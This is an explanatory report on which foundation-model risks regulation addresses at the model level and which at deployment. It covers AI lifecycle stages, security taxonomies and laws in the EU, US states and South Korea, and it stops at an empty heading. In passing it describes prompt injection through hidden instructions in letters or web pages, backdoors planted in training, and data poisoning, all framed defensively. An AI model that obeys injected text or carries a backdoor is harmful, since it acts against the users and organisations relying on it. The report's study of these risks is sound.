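# Which foundation model risks AI regulation addresses at the model level and which at deployment

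## How a language model becomes a product, and where a rule can apply

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others adapt or build on. The best known are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which take in and produce text. European Union law uses the term general-purpose AI model. Usually one company trains the model, other companies build products on it, and hospitals, banks and public offices use those products. Things can go wrong at each stage, so a legislature that wants to prevent harm has to decide which stages to regulate.

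A model-level rule sets duties about how a company builds, tests, secures or documents a model, however people later use it. A deployment-level rule sets duties that depend on the product, service or setting in which people use the model. For example, a limit on what may go into the training data is a model-level rule, while a requirement that a doctor check every computer-drafted note is a deployment-level rule. Neither kind of rule can replace the other, because a doctor's check doesn't remove a stranger's medical history from the training data, and a hospital could still give software trained on clean data to staff who have no time to check its notes.

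### From raw data to a finished model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of an AI product into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration into a system, deployment, and post-deployment monitoring. In practice the stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

Developers first collect a huge number of examples from across the internet. They remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and try to reduce private and copyrighted content. Workers label some of the data by hand.

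Pre-training comes next. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network's output misses the target. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it and many others build on the results.

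Post-training then refines the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, using either human judgments or answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse certain requests. Once training ends, the weights usually stay fixed. Anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model.

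### Release and application

The maker can then release the model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its answers. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. With an API, the maker can still update the model or cut off a customer, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

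A model alone is of little use to a doctor or a bank clerk, so an application developer builds a product around it. The developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions added to whatever the user types. Many products also use retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The developer may install filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and may connect tools that let the model search the web, send messages or change files. A product that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps is an AI agent.

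The organisation that buys the product decides which staff may use it, which records it can access, and whether a person reviews its output. Users' reactions may then go back to the companies upstream as new training data.

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the same pipeline into data, model, distribution and application layers, with responsibility changing hands between each layer and the next. The data team hands its records to the team that trains the model, and that team hands the model over for release. The provider then hands primary accountability to the organisation that uses the product, which typically cannot see the earlier decisions. Batzolis and colleagues judge that controls at deployment alone can seldom repair a fault introduced while the model was being built. They base this on a synthesis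 of earlier literature and did not count incidents, so they give no figure for how often such repairs succeed. The reason repair is difficult is still fairly clear, because a filter can block some of what a faulty model produces but does not change its weights.

### Model, system and service

GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system because it combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction in *Recital 97*, under which a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

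The line between model and system is harder to apply to individual parts. Sun, Parker and colleagues (*Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026) searched academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (chiefly the weights) and the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects them.

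Under this test, the system prompt and a retrieval database are outside the model because neither consists of trained parameters. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains and attaches to an existing model, is inside. Filters are hard to classify because some follow fixed rules and others are small trained models. Training data falls within the model's scope because it shaped the weights, but documents that the software looks up during use belong to the system. Sun and colleagues concede that some cases remain open, including whether an agent's tools count as part of the system.

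Companies' labels are a poor guide to whether a document describes a model or a product. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" with GPT-4. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro covers product-level safety filtering.

A service is a system offered to users, with accounts, terms of use and an operator who can switch it off. Some laws apply to services and never define a model. Laws also differ in how they treat access through an API. In the EU, selling API access is one way of placing a model on the market. Under the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company that offers generative AI through a programmable interface is a service provider.

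### Who does what

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes four roles. A foundation model provider trains and releases the model. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further, and an integrator builds a model into an application and decides the application's purpose. A deployer uses the finished system in its work. Fine-tuners and integrators are both downstream developers because they start from a model that another company made.

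*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, uses "provider" for anyone who develops a model or a system and places it on the market under their own name. The company that trains a language model is therefore the provider of a model, and a company that sells a medical application built on it is the provider of a system. "The model's maker" and "the application's developer" are clearer names for the two.

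One company can fill several roles. If it builds its own model into its own product, EU law applies both the duties for models and the duties for systems. A company's role also depends on the technique it chooses. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, point out that fine-tuning changes the model, while better prompts and retrieval arguably do not, so they suggest prompts and retrieval to companies that want to avoid a provider's obligations. The legal boundary can therefore influence engineering decisions for reasons other than safety.

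Teichmann argues that a party's duties should depend on control, along with foreseeability, benefit and capability. Control is the most useful of these for sorting risks, because a duty achieves little if the party that bears it cannot change whatever causes the risk.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

It is tempting to label each law "model" or "deployment" and stop there. Four questions give a more exact answer:

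1. What triggers the rule: training a model, releasing it, offering a service, or using a product for a particular purpose?
2. Who bears the duty: the model's maker, the application's developer, or the deployer?
3. What must that party change or document: the training data, the weights, the product, or the way staff work with it?
4. At what moment must it act: before training, before release, before use, or throughout use?

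For a simple rule, all four answers fall at the same level. If a law requires hospitals to have a clinician approve each AI-drafted note, they all fall at deployment, because use in patient care triggers the duty, the hospital bears it, the hospital's working routine has to change, and the approval is repeated for every note.

Deployment can trigger a rule that also regulates how a model is trained. The Chinese central government's measures apply when someone offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, and they exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public. Providers' duties include using lawful sources of training data and obtaining consent for personal information in it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China,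 supports the official filing of such services. It requires a provider to sample a data source before collecting from it, and to leave the source alone if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The provider must also inspect the model regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

Such a rule is triggered by deployment but regulates something inside the model. The timing is also odd, because the company has to sample its data long before the public service exists. The duty falls on whoever runs the service, but a company that rents its model never collected the training data, so in practice it can do little more than choose its supplier carefully.

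A rule can also apply because of the model itself, yet let the maker comply partly through components outside it. EU law requires makers of the most capable models to reduce certain large-scale risks, and Sun and colleagues note that the accompanying code of practice accepts filters and staged API access as ways of doing so.

Enforcement against a service can also fail to address a complaint about the model's weights. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in Italy, partly because it found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data in training. The service returned after OpenAI gave users more information and more rights, but OpenAI did not publicly clarify whether it had removed personal data from earlier training.

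A Chinese criminal case depended on the same distinction. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application built on another company's model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the ability to write such material was inherent in the model. The court instead considered their changes to the system prompt, their safety settings and the design of the conversations, all of which they controlled. The developers appealed.

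### A hospital's note-taking assistant

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that listens to consultations and drafts the medical notes. Such products are already in use, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes them as turning speech directly into structured documents such as notes and letters. One company made the language model and sells access through an API. A second company, the application's developer, wrote the system prompt, connected the assistant to patient records, and gave it a tool for sending letters. The hospital is the deployer, and in England it would remain responsible for deploying the assistant safely, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*.

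Being responsible for a fault and being able to fix it are different things, as five possible faults show.

| Fault | Hospital | Application's developer | Model's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note contains a symptom nobody mentioned | Can catch it by checking the note | Can make it rarer with better prompts or another model | Can make it rarer through training |
| An interpreter mistranslates the patient and the note repeats the error | Can fix it | Can help to detect it | Cannot fix it |
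| The assistant retrieves another patient's record | Can restrict access to records | Can fix it | Cannot fix it |
| Someone planted a backdoor during training | Can only stop using the product | Can change supplier | Can try to remove it, or retrain |
| An incoming letter contains a hidden instruction and the assistant follows it | Can limit what the assistant reaches | Can limit its tools | Can make the model less susceptible |

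Invented content, or hallucination, is the most familiar of these. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences. The hallucination rate was 1.47 percent and the omission rate 3.45 percent, and 44 percent of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. An application's developer and a model's maker can both lower such rates. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, the researchers improved their notes by rewriting the prompt, which a developer can do, and again by moving to a newer, larger model, which only a maker can supply. But the newer model also wrote longer notes for clinicians to read.

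The hospital itself can check the notes that the product writes. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their AI scribe safe as long as someone checked each note before submission. The researchers added that outsiders can hardly validate such products independently because the underlying models are proprietary, so they must judge the products by their output.

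The interpreter makes the mistake in the consulting room. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that in simulated consultations, one product carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into the note and another carried 12. The sample is small. A more accurate language model would not obviously help, because an accurate record of a wrong translation is still wrong. The hospital can hire better interpreters and have clinicians confirm important details with the patient. The developer could perhaps add a feature that compares the patient's original words with the translation.

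When the assistant retrieves the wrong patient's record, the model may have correctly summarised the text it received. The fault is in the search software or the permissions around it, which the model's maker does not control.

By contrast, the hospital cannot see a backdoor, and the application's developer cannot remove one through an API. If the developer had downloaded the weights instead, it could try to repair the model by training it further, so how the model is released affects who can act.

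The hidden instruction is prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows text that it should have treated as data. The maker can train the model to resist such instructions, though not with complete success. The developer can have the assistant ask a clinician before it sends any letter, and the hospital can block its access to records it does not need. A rule that binds only the maker would not change how the assistant sends letters or which records it can read.

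## What security analyses of language models found

The five faults in one hospital product are only a sample of what can go wrong with a language model and the software around it. Security researchers have produced several lists that try to cover everything. The lists overlap a good deal but draw the line between the model and the product in different places, so a legislature that uses one of them also adopts its version of that line.

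### How an architectural risk analysis works

An architectural risk analysis is a security review that lists what can go wrong in each part of a system's design, whereas ordinary bug-hunting looks for mistakes in particular lines of code. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) saw machine learning heading the same way as early software security, when hackers found bugs, the press covered them, and companies patched each one without changing how they built software. The group works at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small Virginia think tank co-founded by Gary McGraw, who had spent decades in software security.

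The analysts begin by drawing the system as a set of components, with arrows for the flow of information. McGraw and colleagues used nine, which fit almost any machine learning system:

1. raw data in the world
2. dataset assembly
3. datasets, divided into training, validation and test sets
4. the learning algorithm
5. evaluation
6. inputs
7. the model
8. the inference algorithm, which runs the trained model
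9. outputs

One security analysis applied the scheme to Google's translation system. The raw data included Wikipedia articles and news sites, and dataset assembly turned this text into pairs of sentences in two languages. The system's inputs were sentences in the source language, and its outputs were sentences in the target language.

Next the analysts consider what an attacker or a careless engineer could do to each component. They label each risk with the component, a number and a short name so that engineers can refer to it elsewhere. The first risk under raw data is confidentiality, because a model trained on sensitive records holds traces of them that an outsider may be able to extract through ordinary use. Another risk under raw data is legal. A court or a privacy law may require a company to delete someone's data, but it is hard to say what deletion would mean short of retraining the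 model from scratch, which is expensive and often infeasible.

For each component, the analysts list the risks and then the controls that might reduce them. They then look at the system as a whole and choose the ten most important risks. McGraw and colleagues identified 78 risks in all.

Many of the 78 risks don't require an attacker. The analysis includes poor engineering as a security problem, on the view that nobody can secure an unreliable system. Its top ten risks for 2020 therefore include results that nobody can reproduce and models that memorise their training data instead of learning from it, as well as deliberate attacks such as data poisoning.

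The result is a baseline, so engineers still have to analyse their own system. It rests on the judgement of a few experts, who did not measure how often each failure occurs. McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that they did the work mostly to organise their own thinking.

### Berryville's analysis of language models

On 24 January 2024 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*, by McGraw, Harold Figueroa, Katie McMahon and Richie Bonett. They adapted the 78 general risks to language models and arrived at 81, according to the institute's publications page, *BIML Results*.

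More importantly, the diagram redrawn for language models puts four of the nine components inside a black box that the vendor controls, as McGraw told the journalist Dennis Fisher in *Q&A*. The vendor decides which training set to use, how to divide it, and what analysis will show that training is finished. A customer who buys or rents the model accepts those decisions and their risks.

The analysis places 23 of the 81 risks, or 28 percent, inside the black box, where a model's users can neither see nor change them. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), McGraw describes these black box risks as risk decisions that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta make on their customers' behalf. He told TechTarget that they are present in closed and open models, both small and large. That is plausible for open models, because a company can publish a model's weights without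 publishing the data used to train it.

Few customers can train their own model. McGraw told Rik Farrow, who interviewed him for the computing association USENIX, that all the case text in Virginia law would be far too little to train a language model. The companies that had gathered enough data had stopped sharing it, which he calls data feudalism. Cost also limits research, since nobody will spend tens of millions of dollars on a second model just to learn how a different dataset would have changed the result. The institute put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. McGraw said he got such figures by "fishing around a lot" because OpenAI had stopped publishing them.

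### The most serious risks, as of 2024

The institute put recursive pollution at the top of its ten most serious risks. Language models produce errors, people post the output online, and the next generation of models trains on it. McGraw compares this to the howl of a guitar held too close to its amplifier. The 2020 analysis had listed such feedback loops as just one of many entries under raw data, and mentioned a rumour that Google's translation system had trained on its own translations. Four years later, the web held far more machine-written text.

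Farrow and McGraw discussed six others from the top ten:

- Data debt is the stock of errors and rubbish that a maker takes on when it trains on datasets too large to check.
- Improper use means giving a language model work that doesn't suit it. Their example was medicine.
- Prompt manipulation is the use of cleverly worded input to get round a model's restrictions.
- Poison in the data is harmful material in the training set, whether somebody planted it or the maker simply scraped it up.
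- Data ownership covers disputes over copyrighted or private material that someone may be able to recover from the model.
- Encoding integrity concerns the way text becomes numbers before the model processes it, which can introduce a bias that no human chose.

Most of these seven start with the training data. Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, topped the 2020 list. So the institute had shifted its focus from the inputs attackers give a finished model to the data used to train it.

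Some of what McGraw said about the models themselves in early 2024 is out of date. He told Farrow that language models do not reason or think and only predict the next words, and he told Fisher that one would write a terrible novel. By June 2026, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) was describing models that plan, execute code and act across organisations. The institute's point about who controls the training data still holds, because it does not depend on how capable the model is.

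### The recommendation to regulate the model first

The institute wants regulators to deal with foundation models first and their downstream use second, according to its press release, printed in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024). In its report, as quoted by Dark Reading, the institute calls it "folly" to control the use of language models without controlling their design. In the report's milder summary, reproduced in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), it asks for rules on how companies build models and what they build them from, in addition to rules on use.

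From page 21 onward, the report gives regulators a suggestion for each of the 23 black box risks. McGraw told Farrow that each suggestion concerns either managing the risk or opening the box enough to examine it. He compares the disclosure he wants to the ingredients label on a can of food. The vendor would state what went into the model and how the model was fine-tuned, and a customer could then ask why the ingredients included text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'*, he asks for a list of exactly what each vendor scraped from the internet. According to the press release, vendors should also explain how their models work.

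These are mostly disclosure duties, and they are purely model-level rules. Disclosure does not fix flaws in the data, and McGraw conceded to Farrow that knowing the data's sources would not explain how the network reaches its answers. Knowing them would still give customers some basis for choosing a model. According to the report's summary, customers have no useful measures for comparing models.

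McGraw does not think testing can fill that gap. He told Farrow that attacking a finished model to find weaknesses cannot make it secure, just as it did not make ordinary software secure. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) extends the argument to benchmarks.

The count of 23 risks gives the recommendation little support on its own. The other 58 risks, 72 percent of the total, lie outside the black box, and splitting or merging entries differently could change either count. The better argument is that a customer can do almost nothing about the 23 but can do something about many of the 58.

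### Lists by OWASP, NIST and the BSI

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, ranks the ten main vulnerabilities of language-model applications and keeps a separate list for agents. Because it analyses applications, its work mainly suits the people who write them. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions*, for example, turns an early version of the ranking (1.1) into questions that the university's security team discusses with software developers at the start of a code review. Developers can answer for their code and their choice of supplier, but hardly for the data used to train the supplier's model. OWASP recalculates the ranking every few years from data on actual vulnerabilities. This gives it a firmer empirical basis than Berryville's diagram, although it can only include weaknesses that somebody has already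 found.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a taxonomy intended to give researchers a common vocabulary. According to Dark Reading, the January 2024 edition separates predictive models from generative ones. Attackers may threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of either kind, and they may also abuse generative models, for example through a prompt injection that reaches other people's queries or resources. NIST issued a further edition in 2025. Because the taxonomy covers attacks, an error that needs no attacker, such as an invented symptom in a medical note, doesn't fit naturally into it.

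McGraw accuses NIST of collecting known attacks and assuming that a system which survives them is secure. Apostol Vassilev, a co-author of the taxonomy, does not seem to assume this. He told Dark Reading that practically all existing defences are limited and incomplete, and that malicious prompts can eventually get past any set of rules. He and McGraw disagree mainly about whether a catalogue of attacks is a good place to start, and less about how weak the defences are.

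Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) casts its net wider. In a document that the office revised in April 2024, Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI Models*, describe 28 risks and sort them by what the person at the keyboard is doing:

- Eleven arise when people use a language model properly. They include invented facts, insecure program code, and excessive trust in fluent answers.
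- Seven arise from misuse, such as writing fraudulent emails or malware. The model works as designed here, so the BSI does not treat these as attacks on AI.
- Ten come from attacks on the model or its data. The attacker may try to extract information, manipulate the input, or poison the model.

This arrangement is useful to the BSI's intended readers, companies deciding whether to adopt a model. It is less useful for assigning responsibility, because one cause can produce risks in all three groups. For instance, collecting training data without checking it can lead a model to make false statements in proper use, and can also allow an attacker to poison the data. Alt and colleagues add that some risks stem from characteristics of the models, and that nobody can remove these risks entirely without limiting what the models can do.

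### Assessing the model, the application and its authority together

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang reviewed the research literature and described typical weaknesses and defences at eight stages of a language model's life cycle: data collection, pretraining, post-training, packaging and supply, retrieval and memory, prompting, tool use, and deployment and maintenance. They checked this scheme against those of OWASP and NIST.

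They consider the name of an attack a poor guide to what went wrong. "Poisoning", for example, may mean tampering with the text a model trained on, a document it retrieves later, a tool's description, or a stored memory. The model's maker controls the training text, while the application's developer usually controls the other three. For each vulnerability, they therefore ask where it arises, which boundary between trusted and untrusted material failed, what authority the model had, and how the defences fit together. They define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact.

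The result of an attack depends most on what the system is authorized to do. A malicious sentence that may only produce bad text in an isolated chatbot can cause an agent to make a payment, delete a file or send an email under the user's name. The model can be the same in both cases, so an assessment of the model alone would give both the same score.

A privacy defence in one part of an application can leave another part exposed. Training a model to memorise less will not stop a hospital's assistant from retrieving another patient's record. Strict file permissions will not help if a developer has pasted a password into the system prompt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that privacy evaluations have to cover the whole application.

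Where possible, the paper favours controls that do not rely on the model's judgement. For example, if a model proposes a database query, ordinary software should check it against fixed rules before it runs. The paper synthesises existing research by others and did not measure how much such controls reduce harm. The reasoning is still sound for actions that software can block, but it is weaker for harms that consist of text, such as bad medical advice, where there may be no forbidden action to block.

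### Where the model ends

The field has not settled on one scheme. Fortune (2026) described AI security guidance in April 2026 as overlapping frameworks with little agreement on where to start, and listed the difference between underlying models and third-party tools as an open question. At least four disagreements affect what a model-level rule would cover.

A vendor's system prompt can be part of the black box without being part of the model. Sun and colleagues' test puts it outside the model. Farrow, however, called prompt-writing by model builders the third step in Berryville's black box, after pre-training and fine-tuning, and McGraw did not dispute the description. This makes sense from the customer's point of view, since a hidden prompt on the vendor's server is as inaccessible as the weights. Because "black box" refers to what the customer cannot access and "model" to a technical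 object, a law written for one will miss part of the other.

*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assigns risks to four modules: input, language model, toolchain and output. The toolchain module includes the software for developing a model as well as the software for deploying it. A flaw in training software would therefore count as a toolchain risk, even if it damaged the model's weights.

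The BSI also defines roles differently from EU law. Its "developer" is anyone who works on the model or its environment, including a person who only configures a finished model for a particular chatbot. The term therefore covers both the company that trained the model and the company that wrote instructions for it, although only the first can change what the model learned.

The lists differ most on prompt injection. The BSI's account, by Alt and colleagues, lists it both as a risk in proper use and as an attack. The risk in proper use comes from the model itself, which does not distinguish instructions from other text. An attacker can exploit this by hiding commands in a web page or email, but only if someone has connected the model to outside material. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang see the root cause as the use of ordinary language for data, instructions and policy at once. They doubt that better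 training alone can fix this, and want the application to control what outside text may authorise. A legislator who followed the BSI's account might reasonably start with the model's maker, and one who followed Hashemi Natanzi and Tang with the application's developer, though both accounts leave some responsibility with the other party.

### Five groups of risk

Sorting the risks by their cause and by who can change that cause is useful for regulation. Five groups cover most of the listed risks. The table gives examples from the BSI's list and the stages at which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang discuss similar problems.

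| Group | Examples in the BSI's list | Stages in the 2026 survey | Who can change the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | False, private or poisoned text; training on machine-written text | Data collection, pretraining | The model's maker |
| Weights | Cloning a model; poisoning it directly | Pretraining, post-training, packaging and supply | The maker, then anyone who holds a copy |
| Learned capabilities and safeguards | Help with malware or fraud; prompts that defeat learned rules | Post-training, prompting | Mainly the maker |
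| Injected instructions and permissions | Text taken as an instruction; hidden commands in web pages and emails | Retrieval and memory, prompting, tools | The maker for susceptibility; the developer and deployer for permissions |
| Opacity | Unexplainable answers; dependence on the vendor | No stage of its own | The maker for what it keeps secret; nobody fully for the rest |

Training data and weights are separate groups because different events put them at risk. A developer can train on clean data and still have the weights stolen, or publish the weights and have someone else remove the safeguards. Even perfect protection of the weights does not address a poisoned document in the training data.

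Learned capabilities belong in a separate group because they can be dangerous even when nothing has malfunctioned. In 2024, Alt and colleagues thought that generative AI could do little to make up for an attacker's lack of expertise in programming and security. That judgement becomes outdated quickly as models improve, whereas a faulty permission remains a problem whichever model is used.

The BSI rightly distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A vendor may refuse to disclose what it trained its model on, but a law can require it to. Even the vendor, however, cannot fully explain why its model gives a particular answer, so a disclosure rule cannot solve that problem.

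A few entries fit none of the five. Improper use, listed by Berryville, and excessive trust in fluent answers, listed by the BSI, both begin with the people who choose a task for the model or rely on its output. The maker can warn against these mistakes, but only the organisation using the product can prevent them, so a rule about them has to apply at deployment.

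## Which laws bind the model and which bind its use

Legislatures have written rules for particular events, such as training a very large model or using software to decide on a loan, so none of the five groups of risk has its own law. Each rule covers whichever risks come with the event.

As of December 2026, training or releasing a large model triggers the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois, and one article of South Korea's AI Basic Act. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and US laws define it by the compute used in training. Offering a service, or using a model in a particular way, triggers the rest of the EU AI Act, China's rules on generative AI and Colorado's law on automated decisions. The US Congress has passed neither kind of law for frontier models, but several pending bills would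 change what the states may do.

### The EU's rules for models

Articles 51 to 56 of the EU AI Act bind providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. The Act defines these models by their generality and their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission added a compute threshold in guidelines of July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only an indicator. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count because it can only transcribe speech, which is a narrow task.

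Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can estimate the compute with a common formula:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor is six because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

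That puts Llama 3.1 in the Act's upper tier. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also place a smaller model in this tier because of its abilities or its number of users, and it can change the threshold.

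Makers in both tiers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. In the upper tier, makers must also test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The lower tier therefore mostly requires paperwork, while the upper tier can require a company to change the model or its safeguards.

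Under the guidelines, a downstream developer also becomes a model provider when it modifies a model using more than a third of the compute that went into the original training. Few fine-tuners come near that figure, so most take on none of these duties.

The rules for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but makers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

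### The EU's rules for systems

The Act's other set of rules applies according to a system's purpose, regardless of training compute. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

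High-risk systems are the next category below the bans, and include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The classification depends on the system's purpose, so a recruitment tool is high-risk even if it is built on a small model, and a general chatbot built on the largest model is high-risk only if someone gives it a high-risk purpose. If a customer does that, Article 25 can make the customer the provider of the system, with a provider's duties.

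Most of the duties fall on the system's provider, which must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers have fewer duties, including following the instructions and assigning competent staff to supervise the system. These duties apply to the system and its use, although a provider that trains its own model must also check the training data.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, as 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and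 machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Papers written earlier in 2026 often give the old date, 2 August 2026, for stand-alone systems.

The delay did not affect most of the transparency duties in Article 50. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine, and providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. As 高 explains, providers whose systems were already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, but deployers got no extension.

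Rules for the model and rules for its use can both apply to the hospital's note-taking assistant. The company that made the language model has had duties since August 2025. If the assistant counts as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, the application's developer and the hospital, as deployer, will also have duties under the rules for high-risk systems from August 2028. If it only drafts notes and is not such a device, it will probably never be high-risk, in which case the rules for the model are the main part of the Act that applies.

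The Commission's AI Office supervises model makers, while national authorities supervise most systems. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, but according to 高, only eight had done so by March 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the omnibus changes.

### California, New York and Illinois

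California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Center Forward (2026) called it the most comprehensive AI regulation in any US state at the time it passed. The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Llama 3.1 was trained with far fewer operations than California's threshold.

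A company above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report when it releases a new model. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a safety framework.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now has nearly the same scope as California's law. It originally covered models that had passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments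 as aligning the act with California's. A large developer is now one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Department of Financial Services may write more detailed rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the law as applying to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a company can come under it without having an office there.

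Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes as based on the other two. It mainly adds an independent audit for large developers. KPMG suggests that the three laws together could become a national standard in practice, since a company that sells one model across the country would be unlikely to prepare a separate safety framework for each state.

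All three laws are model-level rules because training a model triggers them and the model's maker bears the duty. But they mostly require the maker to produce documents and procedures. No state tells a developer what data to use or how well its model must refuse dangerous requests. The company writes its own framework, and the law requires the company to follow it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed and that the more modest ones, which resemble what companies already do, became law. A weak framework could satisfy the duty to publish one, so the laws' effect depends heavily on whether outsiders notice and object.

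### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has both kinds of trigger. Article 32 requires a company to identify and reduce risks across an AI system's life cycle if the compute used to train it reaches a level set by government decree. The decree sets this level at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. Although the article refers to a "system", the threshold measures the compute used to train a model.

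Other articles apply according to how AI is used and have no compute threshold. A company that offers generative AI must tell users so and label the output. A company that offers "high-impact" AI, for instance in health care, hiring or loan decisions, must also manage risks and ensure human oversight.

The law binds businesses that develop AI or offer products or services using it, but not people who only use those products. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool might count as a business offering a service or as a user, depending on how it uses the tool.

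South Korea uses revenue for a different purpose than California does. It helps determine which foreign companies must appoint a local representative, not whether a model is risky. A foreign company must appoint one if its total revenue in the previous year reached 1 trillion won, its revenue from AI services reached 10 billion won, or its services averaged at least a million Korean users a day. The duties already apply, but companies face little pressure to meet them because the government has promised at least a year without fines.

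### Rules that start with a service or a decision

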